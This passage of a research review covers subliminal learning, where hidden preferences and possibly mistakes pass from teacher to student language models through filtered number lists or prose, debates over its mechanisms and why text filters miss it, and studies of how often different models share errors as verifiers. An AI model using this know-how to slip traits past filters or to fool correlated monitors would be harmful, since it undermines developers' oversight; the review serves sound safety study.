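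Soft labels are more reliable partly because the preference is partly visible in them. Even in a sentence about train timetables, the teacher may give "bear" a slightly higher probability than other models would, and the student learns to copy that probability. The team tested this by limiting the comparison to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removing 43 tokens that spell animal names, and transfer dropped sharply. Almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a version with 410 million weights, although some still passed between identical models. A hidden signal that needs a shared base model may therefore account for only a small part of soft-label transfer between different models.

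The text filter also wasn't perfect. A larger model, asked to look for subtle references to the animal, flagged 0.29% of the text from students of biased teachers and 0.09% of the text from controls. The hard-label and soft-label teachers had acquired their preferences in different ways, so the results aren't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

The strength of a teacher's own preference only partly predicts how much of it the teacher will pass on. The team built 102 teachers from one Pythia model and used them to write number lists. Preference strength explained about 74% of the variation in how these teachers ranked for transfer. With soft labels, teachers with similar preferences could have very different effects on their students. When the team moved the remark about bears from the end of the documents to the start, the teachers favoured bears about as strongly as before, but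 their students acquired far less of the preference. First-person remarks ("I've always found bears endearing") produced the teachers with the strongest preference, but their students had the weakest.

Few developers can get soft labels from a competitor's commercial chatbot. They can get them from their own models, as when a company distils a large model into a cheaper one, or from any model whose weights are public. Training on soft labels is simplest when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. Two vendors that use soft labels from the same downloadable Qwen model could each take over its preferences, even if their own models share no weights with it.

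### Ordinary text between model families

The experiments with numbers are useful because they exclude meaningful content, but developers mostly train students on explanations, code and conversations. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews four earlier studies and reports that a teacher's influence crosses between model families more readily through natural language than through numbers. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write a million number sequences while under an instruction to love cats, then trained two students on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, Meta's Llama 3.1, did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but they found the same gap in a smaller experiment with two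 runs for each student.

Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after the researchers had filtered it for references to the trait. They point out that prose can carry a wider range of meanings than a list of numbers. A teacher that prefers cats might write about quiet homes and independent characters more often than another model would, and any student could learn from that, whatever its weights. This would be closer to ordinary learning from biased text than to a signal that only related models can pick up.

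In one of these studies, by Aden-Ali and colleagues, the teacher wrote none of the training data. According to Hu and colleagues, the method takes existing examples of preferred and rejected answers and selects those that best agree with a model instructed to favour some trait. Training on the selection can then pass on the trait. A model also influenced the selection of text in FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus that Hugging Face filtered with the help of Llama 3's grades. Hugging Face wasn't selecting for a hidden trait, so the experiment doesn't show that FineWeb-Edu passes on Llama's preferences, but it does show that human authorship of the text doesn't rule this out.

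For the law firm's models, Heron and Tern, this suggests that errors stated in the text matter more than hidden signals. Tern doesn't share initial weights with Marl, the chatbot that wrote its legal training answers. Tern can learn Marl's wrong notice period from those answers and may pick up some of Marl's habits from the prose. The number experiments suggest that little else would pass between such different models. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on answers by another model built from the same Qwen weights has more reason to worry about picking up traits that no reader could see in the answers.

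### Related traits and pictures

A student may also acquire a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured how the student's probability for all 30 options changed. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. They measured each change as a ratio, so a rise from 1% to 4% counted the same as one from 10% to 40%.

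The comparison covered 900 teachers and their students across 30 combinations of model, type of trait and training data. In 678 cases (75%), another option gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those cases, that option belonged to the same group as the favourite, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. The pattern also appeared when the training data consisted of chemical symbols, solutions to school mathematics problems or computer code. Each teacher shared a base model with its student.

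Nobody in these studies tested whether mistakes behave like preferences. If they do, a check for one inherited fault could miss a related one. For example, a buyer who knows that Marl misstates the notice period under one statute might test Tern on that statute, find the correct answer, and overlook a similar mistake about another statute.

Training on number lists can change how a model represents images. Amjith and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and pictures, and trained students only on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. They then measured how each student internally represented unrelated photographs. In 53 of 56 students, these representations had moved towards that of the teacher's favourite. For animals and colours, the average movement was only about 5% of the distance between the representations of pictures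 with the trait and pictures without it.

The same language model processes prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, so the researchers could replace it with a student. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often with a cat student than with the original model. Owls and leopards increased by similar amounts for other prompts. Favourite colours and art styles increased by less than one point. Naver similarly borrowed its vision encoder from Qwen. The experiment suggests that a borrowed component can bring a trait into a system whose other parts never had contact with the teacher.

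The students often acquired a teacher's subject without its opinion of that subject. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The colour crimson was an exception. Students named it as their favourite in only 3% of answers when the teacher hated it, compared with 65% when the teacher loved it. A trait can therefore change as it passes to the student, so a developer can't assume that a student shares its teacher's judgement about a subject just because it brings the subject up more often.

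### From preferences to mistakes

A verifier is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the reporter, and the transfer of a preference for owls doesn't show that mistakes transfer too. The experiment closest to that question tested a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B to count letters in words, had it answer general requests, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. The copy got better at counting letters, while a control copy trained on answers from a model without the extra practice stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6%. If a skill can pass this way between copies of one model, a weakness might too, but the experiment didn't test that.

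Most of the evidence also comes from small models. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 4,000 times as many weights as Pythia-160M. Tang and colleagues say that the strength of transfer may differ in larger models and in models further trained as chatbots. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, which a commercial developer would try to avoid. In OLMo, the training did little damage. Some traits also don't pass on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer when the trait was a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

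In nearly all of these experiments, a student learned from a single teacher's output. Commercial developers mix synthetic data from several teachers with a much larger amount of human writing, and other material appears to weaken the signal. In one of the tests with resampled numbers, Tang and colleagues gave some students lists that contained a single number, drawn at a biased teacher's frequencies, and gave others the same number followed by nine from the unmodified model. The second group acquired less of the preference. Hu and colleagues' program could still identify the trait in mixed datasets whenever training on them changed the student.

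## Explanations of why traits pass between related models

Researchers don't yet agree on how hidden traits pass from a teacher model to a student. Developers need to know this to keep such traits out of a student. Cloud and colleagues offered a short mathematical argument about two models that start from the same weights. Others have since looked for the part of the data that transmits the trait and for what changes inside the student. Some of their explanations are compatible, but they conflict over how much the transfer depends on the fine-tuning method.

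### The argument from a shared starting point

The teacher and the student start from the same weights, w. A little further training has changed the teacher's weights to w + D, where D lists the small change to each weight. The student's weights are still w. For a given input, f(w) is the model's output, which for a language model is its scores for the possible next tokens. J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

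Because D is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately f(w) + JD, so they differ from the student's by JD. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. At the start, the gradient of that error with respect to the student's weights is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, scaled by a small number η, the learning rate:

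student's step = η JᵀJD

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with D. This means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results, which gives a positive number when the changes mostly agree:

D · (η JᵀJD) = η‖JD‖²

‖JD‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in JD, so it can't be negative. If it is zero, the student doesn't move; otherwise, the student moves towards the teacher.

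A model with two weights shows both cases. For an input (a, b), let its output be the first weight times a plus the second weight times b, and let D be (0.1, 0.2) and η be 0.1. For the input (1, 1), JD is 0.3 and the student moves by (0.03, 0.03). The inner product of this move with D is 0.009, which equals 0.1 × 0.3². For the input (2, −1), JD is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the teacher and student give the same output and the student's weights don't change.

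The derivation holds whatever the subject of the input, which is why lists of numbers can be enough to pass on a trait. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls in one small gradient step, D points in the direction that makes "owl" more likely, and a student that moves in a similar direction will also favour owls slightly more. The derivation also applies to mistakes, so if the teacher's further training taught it a wrong notice period, D includes that change.

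The argument assumes that both models start from exactly the same weights, that D and the student's step are small, and that the student reduces squared error by plain gradient descent. It still holds if the student is instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities in the usual way, because this also gives a quantity that can't be negative. The assumption of plain gradient descent matters more, because many developers use Adam, a training method that scales each weight's step separately and can in principle turn the step away from D. The argument applies most directly to soft labels. When the student trains on written text, the push towards the teacher appears only on average over many examples.

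The argument also doesn't cover how far the student moves, what happens after the first step, or what happens when the starting weights differ. If the starting weights differ, the gap between the two models' outputs includes the differences they started with, so it no longer equals JD.

### Tests of the argument in small networks

A student can learn only from changes that show up in the outputs it imitates. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a version of the argument for a teacher that trains on a single example. That version guarantees nothing if the model's internal features for the teacher's example have nothing in common with its features for the student's inputs.

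Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a trait passes from teacher to student. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and clothes, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. Another copy, the student, learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the student picked up almost none of the swap. In a narrow network of a simpler kind, the student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher, and the rate was lower in wider versions. In a quantum model, the paper's main subject, it was 95%.

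This evidence is useful because the trait was a mistake rather than a preference. It suggests that mistakes can pass between models with the same starting point through unrelated outputs, but that ordinary networks may pass them on only weakly. Image classifiers this small are a weak guide to language models.

Zhang and Chen also varied how far the teacher had moved from the shared starting point, using a student trained to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student's accuracy rose as the teacher moved further, then fell once the teacher had moved too far for the small-step approximation to hold. Heavily fine-tuned products built on the same base model may therefore pass on less to each other than near-identical copies would.

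*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines what happens after the first step. Kitkana and Arora repeated an experiment from Cloud and colleagues in which a small network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights but was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

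At each step the team compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were aligned on about 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When the team removed the part of each step that favoured digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the teacher's outputs as well as before. A very weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to transmit the skill, at least in this network.

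### Divergence tokens

In language models, researchers have tried to find which parts of the training text transmit the trait. An early proposal was token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of a particular number, such as 087, because the model computes both from the same internal state. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when they trained only on numbers without such links.

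They attributed the effect instead to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. For instance, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats might continue most of a list identically but write 482 and 417 at one point. The student's training text contains 482 there, which fits one preference better than the other. The trait still passed when they trained students only on these positions, and most of the effect disappeared when they left these positions out.

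*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the trait signal is in text generated by Qwen. It compared each token's probability under prompts that gave the model a trait and under neutral prompts. In 7,288 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, the five tokens with the largest differences in each sequence accounted for an average of 67% of its total difference. For a teacher biased towards malicious responses, the figure was 71%.

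These results locate the signal in the data. They don't explain why a student that trains on 482 should become fonder of owls.

### Steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Adding the vector shifts the model's behaviour in a particular way, for example towards talking about cats.

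The teacher's vector is the average difference between the model's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, measured over many number requests. The student's vector comes from comparing the student with the original model, both under the neutral prompt. The two vectors became more alike over the first 1,000 training steps. In control students, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

They then tested whether the vectors caused the effect in both the teacher and the student. Cancelling the vector in a teacher that still had the cat prompt left its students with almost none of the preference, while students did acquire it from a teacher that had the vector added and no prompt. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced much of the preference without any training, and undoing the change along that vector in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

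The explanation depends on accidental links inside a model. Suppose that adding the cat vector makes Qwen write "cat" more often and also makes it slightly more likely to write 7 after 31. A filter removes every "cat" but leaves the extra 7s. Another copy of Qwen has the same link, so moving its activations along the cat vector helps it predict those 7s. Llama has different links, so its cat direction may not help it predict those 7s at all.

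Two results support this. Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait. Qwen's and OLMo's vectors each helped when the teacher was the same model, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The trait passed much more strongly than without the noise, which should have weakened the transfer if it relied on meaningful links between numbers and animals.

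The steering account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could induce in the original model were mostly the ones students acquired. For example, the vector for raccoons had no effect, and students acquired no preference for them.

Tang and colleagues found steering less useful as a predictor. Among their 102 Pythia teachers, all of which preferred dogs, those with more effective steering vectors passed on more of the preference. But once they accounted for the strength of each teacher's preference, which is easier to measure, steering added almost no predictive power. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Blank and colleagues compared different animals, while Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same favourite. Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect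 in Qwen, and that the effect was much weaker in Google's Gemma.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

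Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks, which set the size of the adapter. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at ranks above and below these. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by memorising which digits are common or by adopting the preference that produced them, and that some adapter sizes favour the second solution.

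The students' behaviour also depended heavily on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained and questioned a rank-8 student under a prompt that named it ChatGPT, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf". Under Qwen's default prompt, 0.9% of the same student's answers did, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the student had no preference for wolves.

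Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. They saw none with plain gradient descent either, even when using LoRA, and concluded that an adaptive method such as Adam is necessary because otherwise a few weights with very large gradients dominate the training.

That would not fit well with the argument from a shared starting point, which assumes plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues tested all four combinations on Pythia-160M, with one teacher that preferred dogs and one that preferred lions. They tried a range of learning rates for each combination.

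| Weights that training adjusts | AdamW (a variant of Adam) | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter only | Preference passed | Preference passed at least as strongly, at a learning rate several hundred times higher |
| All weights | No transfer at any of eight learning rates | Preference passed, but more weakly, especially for lions |

So neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary. Earlier attempts with plain gradient descent may have failed because their learning rates were too low, although Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce another study's successful result even with its settings. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment in which full fine-tuning needed far more than 10,000 examples to pass on a trait.

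The effect is not only a LoRA artifact, but LoRA seems to make transfer easier when data is limited. The student models that picked up the trait in this experiment also lost some general language ability. LoRA's role offers developers little reassurance, because LoRA takes little compute and is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

### How much the number frequencies explain

Tang and colleagues resampled the numbers, keeping their frequencies but not their order. Much of the transfer survived in Pythia, and less in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, little of it had survived shuffling.

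Part of the difference may come from the length of the lists. Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning had trained their Pythia teachers to stop early, and the teachers in the main comparison wrote on average only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list. Lists that short have almost no order for resampling to remove. Among 12 teachers that wrote longer lists, resampling preserved only 11% of the transfer at the end of pretraining, much closer to the earlier results.

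List length is only part of the explanation. For the same 12 ways of training a teacher, resampling preserved 47% and 54% when the team used copies of Pythia saved somewhat earlier in pretraining. When the team paired teachers and students from different stages, the share that resampling preserved depended mostly on the teacher's stage and hardly on the student's. The same model can apparently transmit a preference mainly through frequencies at one stage of training and mainly through order or context at another.

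The frequency result is compatible with divergence tokens. A teacher that writes 482 too often as its first number will differ from other teachers at that position in many lists. The disagreement is about whether the surrounding numbers matter, which seems to vary between models.

### What the explanations imply for filtering

All of these explanations give reasons to doubt that filtering the text for mentions of a trait will stop it from passing to the student. The shared-start argument holds for any input on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, so training still pushes the student towards the teacher even after every mention of owls or notice periods is removed. The argument no longer guarantees this if the developer chooses a student with different starting weights.

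*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested a more precise filter based on the divergence-token account. Removing divergence tokens was the most effective strategy for most animals and models. But finding these tokens requires comparing the teacher with versions of it that have other traits, which is difficult when nobody knows what trait to look for. The study also tried methods that estimate how much each training example influenced the student. Only 10% of the examples, selected by these methods, accounted for much of the effect in some cases but not in others.

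Similarly, a developer who knew that number frequencies carried the signal could resample the numbers to match the frequencies in an unbiased model's output. This would make little sense for legal explanations or code, where changing word frequencies changes the content.

The steering account suggests inspecting the student instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues identified acquired traits by comparing the changes LoRA made to the student with directions that the base model associates with particular words. This requires the weights of both the student and its base model, so a buyer who can only use a commercial model through a website can't do it.

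Another option is to change the training, as in liminal training, which penalises a student for departing from the base model early on. Other researchers had found that this suppressed transfer in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%. Their own method, which removes the trait's part from each training step, worked, but only because they already knew which trait to remove.

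### What they imply for students with unrelated weights

The shared-start, divergence-token and frequency accounts all leave open whether a trait can pass between models with unrelated weights. In the last two accounts, any student can learn that 482 is unusually common in its training data, but whether this also makes it fonder of owls depends on how the student itself links the number to owls internally.

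The steering account is the most specific. It predicts that accidental signals will rarely pass a trait to an unrelated student, while the meaningful effects of a trait, such as a teacher's choice of topics in ordinary prose, can influence any student. This fits the stronger transfer between model families through natural language. Blank and colleagues go further and present their theory as explaining why traits don't transfer between models, but they tested it by scoring text, without training students on another model's numbers. Tang and colleagues did train such students and found weak transfer, even between Pythia and OLMo. None of the explanations fully accounts for this weak transfer.

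## Measurements of how often different models make the same errors

In the subliminal-learning experiments, researchers chose each student's ancestry, but the ancestry of commercial models is usually unknown. Anyone can still give several commercial models the same questions and compare their mistakes. Studies that do this find that models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. It is much harder to tell whether shared ancestry is the cause.

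### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models and uses three sets of responses. The first contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard for open models. The second contains the answers of 71 models, including commercial ones, to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 job descriptions.

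On the two leaderboards, the team measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly. They didn't use overall agreement because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. HELM's questions have four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the rate expected from random choice to 12.7%, and the actual average was 42.3%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

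The team then estimated how much each known feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement. For the résumés, it measured agreement as the correlation between the two models' errors, where an error is the model's rating minus a human rating.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Added if the company is the same | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 (may be chance) |
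| Added if the architecture is the same | 0.08 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Variation between pairs that the recorded features explain | 34% | 61% | 42% |

Models with shared origins make the same errors more often. On Hugging Face, two models with the same company and architecture would give the same wrong answer to about 54% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 40% for two models that share neither. Company and architecture therefore add 14 points, but the 40% figure is already 27 points above chance. On HELM, accuracy matters far more than company. Two very accurate models from rival companies would agree on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company.

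Architecture is also only a rough guide to ancestry, since a developer can copy the design of Meta's Llama and train its own weights from scratch. None of the recorded features covers shared corpora or teachers, which could account for some of the unexplained variation and some of the variation attributed to accuracy in the table.

A few pairs agree too closely for general causes to be likely. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,000 questions, so their answers differed on about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the models. The two could share a base model, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers twice, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

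### The effective number of votes

A buyer who can't find one independent verifier might take a majority vote of several models. How much this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Kohli's nine models each judged whether the second sentence in 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

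The effective number of votes converts this figure into a number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and let s² be the variance of that score, which measures how much it spreads around its average. If n judges make independent errors, the variance of the panel's average score is s²/n, so larger panels give steadier results. If every two judges have error correlation r, each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs adds r·s² to the variance of the total:

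variance of the average = (n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²) / n² = s² × (1 + (n−1)r) / n

A panel of m independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

With n = 9 judges and an error correlation of r = 0.391, the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. It would be 9 if r were 0, and 1 if r were 1. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring it to three. The first five judges already provide 1.95 effective votes.

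The formula assumes that all pairs have the same correlation, but in Kohli's data the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. A second method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16. The formula also describes how steady an average is, and a majority vote can behave differently, so Kohli simulated independent judges with the same kinds of error. The simulated judges' majority vote was right on about 94% of items, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best single member.

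The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, so a unanimous answer is not near-certain to be right. The effective number was similar on two other inference tests (2.35 and 2.48) and on a test of choosing the better of two answers (1.99). Reasoning step by step before answering raised the models' average correlation to 0.456.

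Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only 0.047 above the average for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). With only two same-family pairs, the study is weak evidence about the effect of family. But a buyer who chose Claude to check Gemini because their makers compete would have picked the most correlated pair on the panel.

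### Where an extra check changes the outcome

An extra check can improve a panel without raising its effective number, which is an average over all items. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running the first 20% of each program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.44% to 84.26%, while its effective number went from 2.61 to 2.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

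The whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the panel had split 4–3, because replacing one vote can reverse a 4–3 decision but not one with a wider margin. Accuracy on these programs rose by 11.2 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.8 points (11.2 × 0.162).

A buyer could therefore run an expensive check only on close votes and get the same decisions as from running it every time. That would still leave the 370 of the panel's 569 errors that came from larger majorities. Shu's check also had the unusual advantage that it could never reject a correct program, because it ran some of the same tests that defined which programs were correct. The check alone was right 87.60% of the time and the best single judge 87.16%, both better than any panel in the study.

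### Errors in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.742, 0.748 and 0.822. By the formula above, three forecasters with the average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly below Spiro's own estimate of 1.3.

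These correlations are much higher than Kohli's, partly because the measure inflates them. If one model forecasts 40% for every question and another forecasts 60%, their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 when the outcome is yes, and +0.4 and +0.6 when it is no. The correlation between their errors is 1, even though neither model has learned anything. Subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts produces much of the measured correlation. The résumé ratings have a similar problem, because the team subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores. Spiro contrasts the forecasting result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions.

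The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro compared their bias across five subjects with that of Metaculus users before ChatGPT's release. The two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, and both groups overestimated by 25 points on technology questions. The models may have learned this optimism from human writing, but five subjects are too few to establish this, and the same comparison for later questions found no such similarity between the models and the users.

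### Programs written separately

Programs can share errors even when their programmers didn't copy from one another. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) showed this with 27 programs written separately to one specification. The experiment tested a method for making software safer, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Engineers had already used pairs of separately written programs in an Airbus airliner and in Swedish railway signalling.

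The programmers were students at two American universities who were told not to discuss the work with one another. Their programs had to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more. Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. If failures were independent, then given each program's failure rate, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed.

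The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and thought the specification was clear. Supporters of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

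Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models as the programmers. They asked 23 models to write a program from the original specification in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The team traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the faults in their study. Combining programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

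The student programmers shared no code, but they had taken similar courses and could consult the same textbooks, which is also a kind of common ancestry. Hard problems alone may therefore not explain why their programs failed together. Ron and colleagues say their experiment doesn't separate the equivalent influences on models, overlapping training corpora and related base models, from the difficulty of the task.

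### Other causes of shared errors

Differences in difficulty between questions can produce a correlation as high as the one Kohli measured. Suppose two models with no common ancestor answer 1,000 questions, of which 900 are easy and 100 hard. Each model gets 4% of the easy questions and 64% of the hard ones wrong, or 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both models fail on about 1.4 easy questions and 41 hard ones, or 4.2% of the total. With p = 0.10, the two-model formula from the first section gives r = (0.042 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.36.

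Kohli tried to control for difficulty by sorting the items into three groups according to how much the human labellers had disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors within those groups, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link, reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty as people experience it therefore explains little of the correlation. But some questions may be easy for people and hard for every language model, and Kohli's grouping would miss these.

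Shu's experiment gives a useful comparison because running a test involves no language model and so shares no training data with one. On the main set of programs, the test check's errors had an average correlation of 0.31 with the models' errors, and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 with one another. Some of the faulty programs probably had bugs that neither the first few tests nor a reader would easily notice. On a smaller set of harder problems, the check's errors were almost uncorrelated with the models', at −0.04.

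Unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer, not just fail the same question, because one option is tempting. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one of three wrong options and the rest are split evenly between the other two, unrelated models will agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is very close to HELM's 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are nearer to the truth than others and that more accurate models may prefer them. The one-third agreement expected from random choice is therefore too low a baseline for judging whether two models are related.

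Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Similarly, on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges in Kohli's panel got wrong, fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the supposedly correct answer. A verifier that agrees with a reporter on such items is not at fault. Bradley notes that most official answers are sound, so flawed questions can't account for the general pattern of shared errors.

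Test questions can also leak into training data, which can make models' errors correlate. If two models have memorised the same half of a test and independently get 20% of the other half wrong, each has an overall error rate of 10%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.11. Leakage is a kind of shared data, but a correlation it causes doesn't show whether the models share mistakes on other subjects. In Spiro's study, 27.1% of the questions looked leaked because all three models had forecast the right outcome with near-certainty. Removing them raised the average correlation only from 0.771 to 0.781. Bradley argues that memorisation is an unlikely reason for a model to choose a wrong answer almost every time. This is reasonable unless the model memorised a copy containing the wrong answer.

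Most companies also fine-tune their chatbots to give answers that people rate as helpful, and Spiro suggests this could give separate models the same habits, such as overconfidence. None of these studies tested that idea, and doing so would require models that differ only in their fine-tuning.

Accurate models may also become more alike because there are fewer ways to be nearly right than badly wrong. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more, even when different companies made them. Part of the effect may come from how agreement is measured, because as two models improve, the questions both still get wrong are increasingly the hardest or mislabelled ones, where they are likely to agree anyway. The best models may also have learned from more of the same synthetic data, and researchers who don't know what the models were trained on would attribute the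 resulting agreement to accuracy.

### What secret training data leave unsettled

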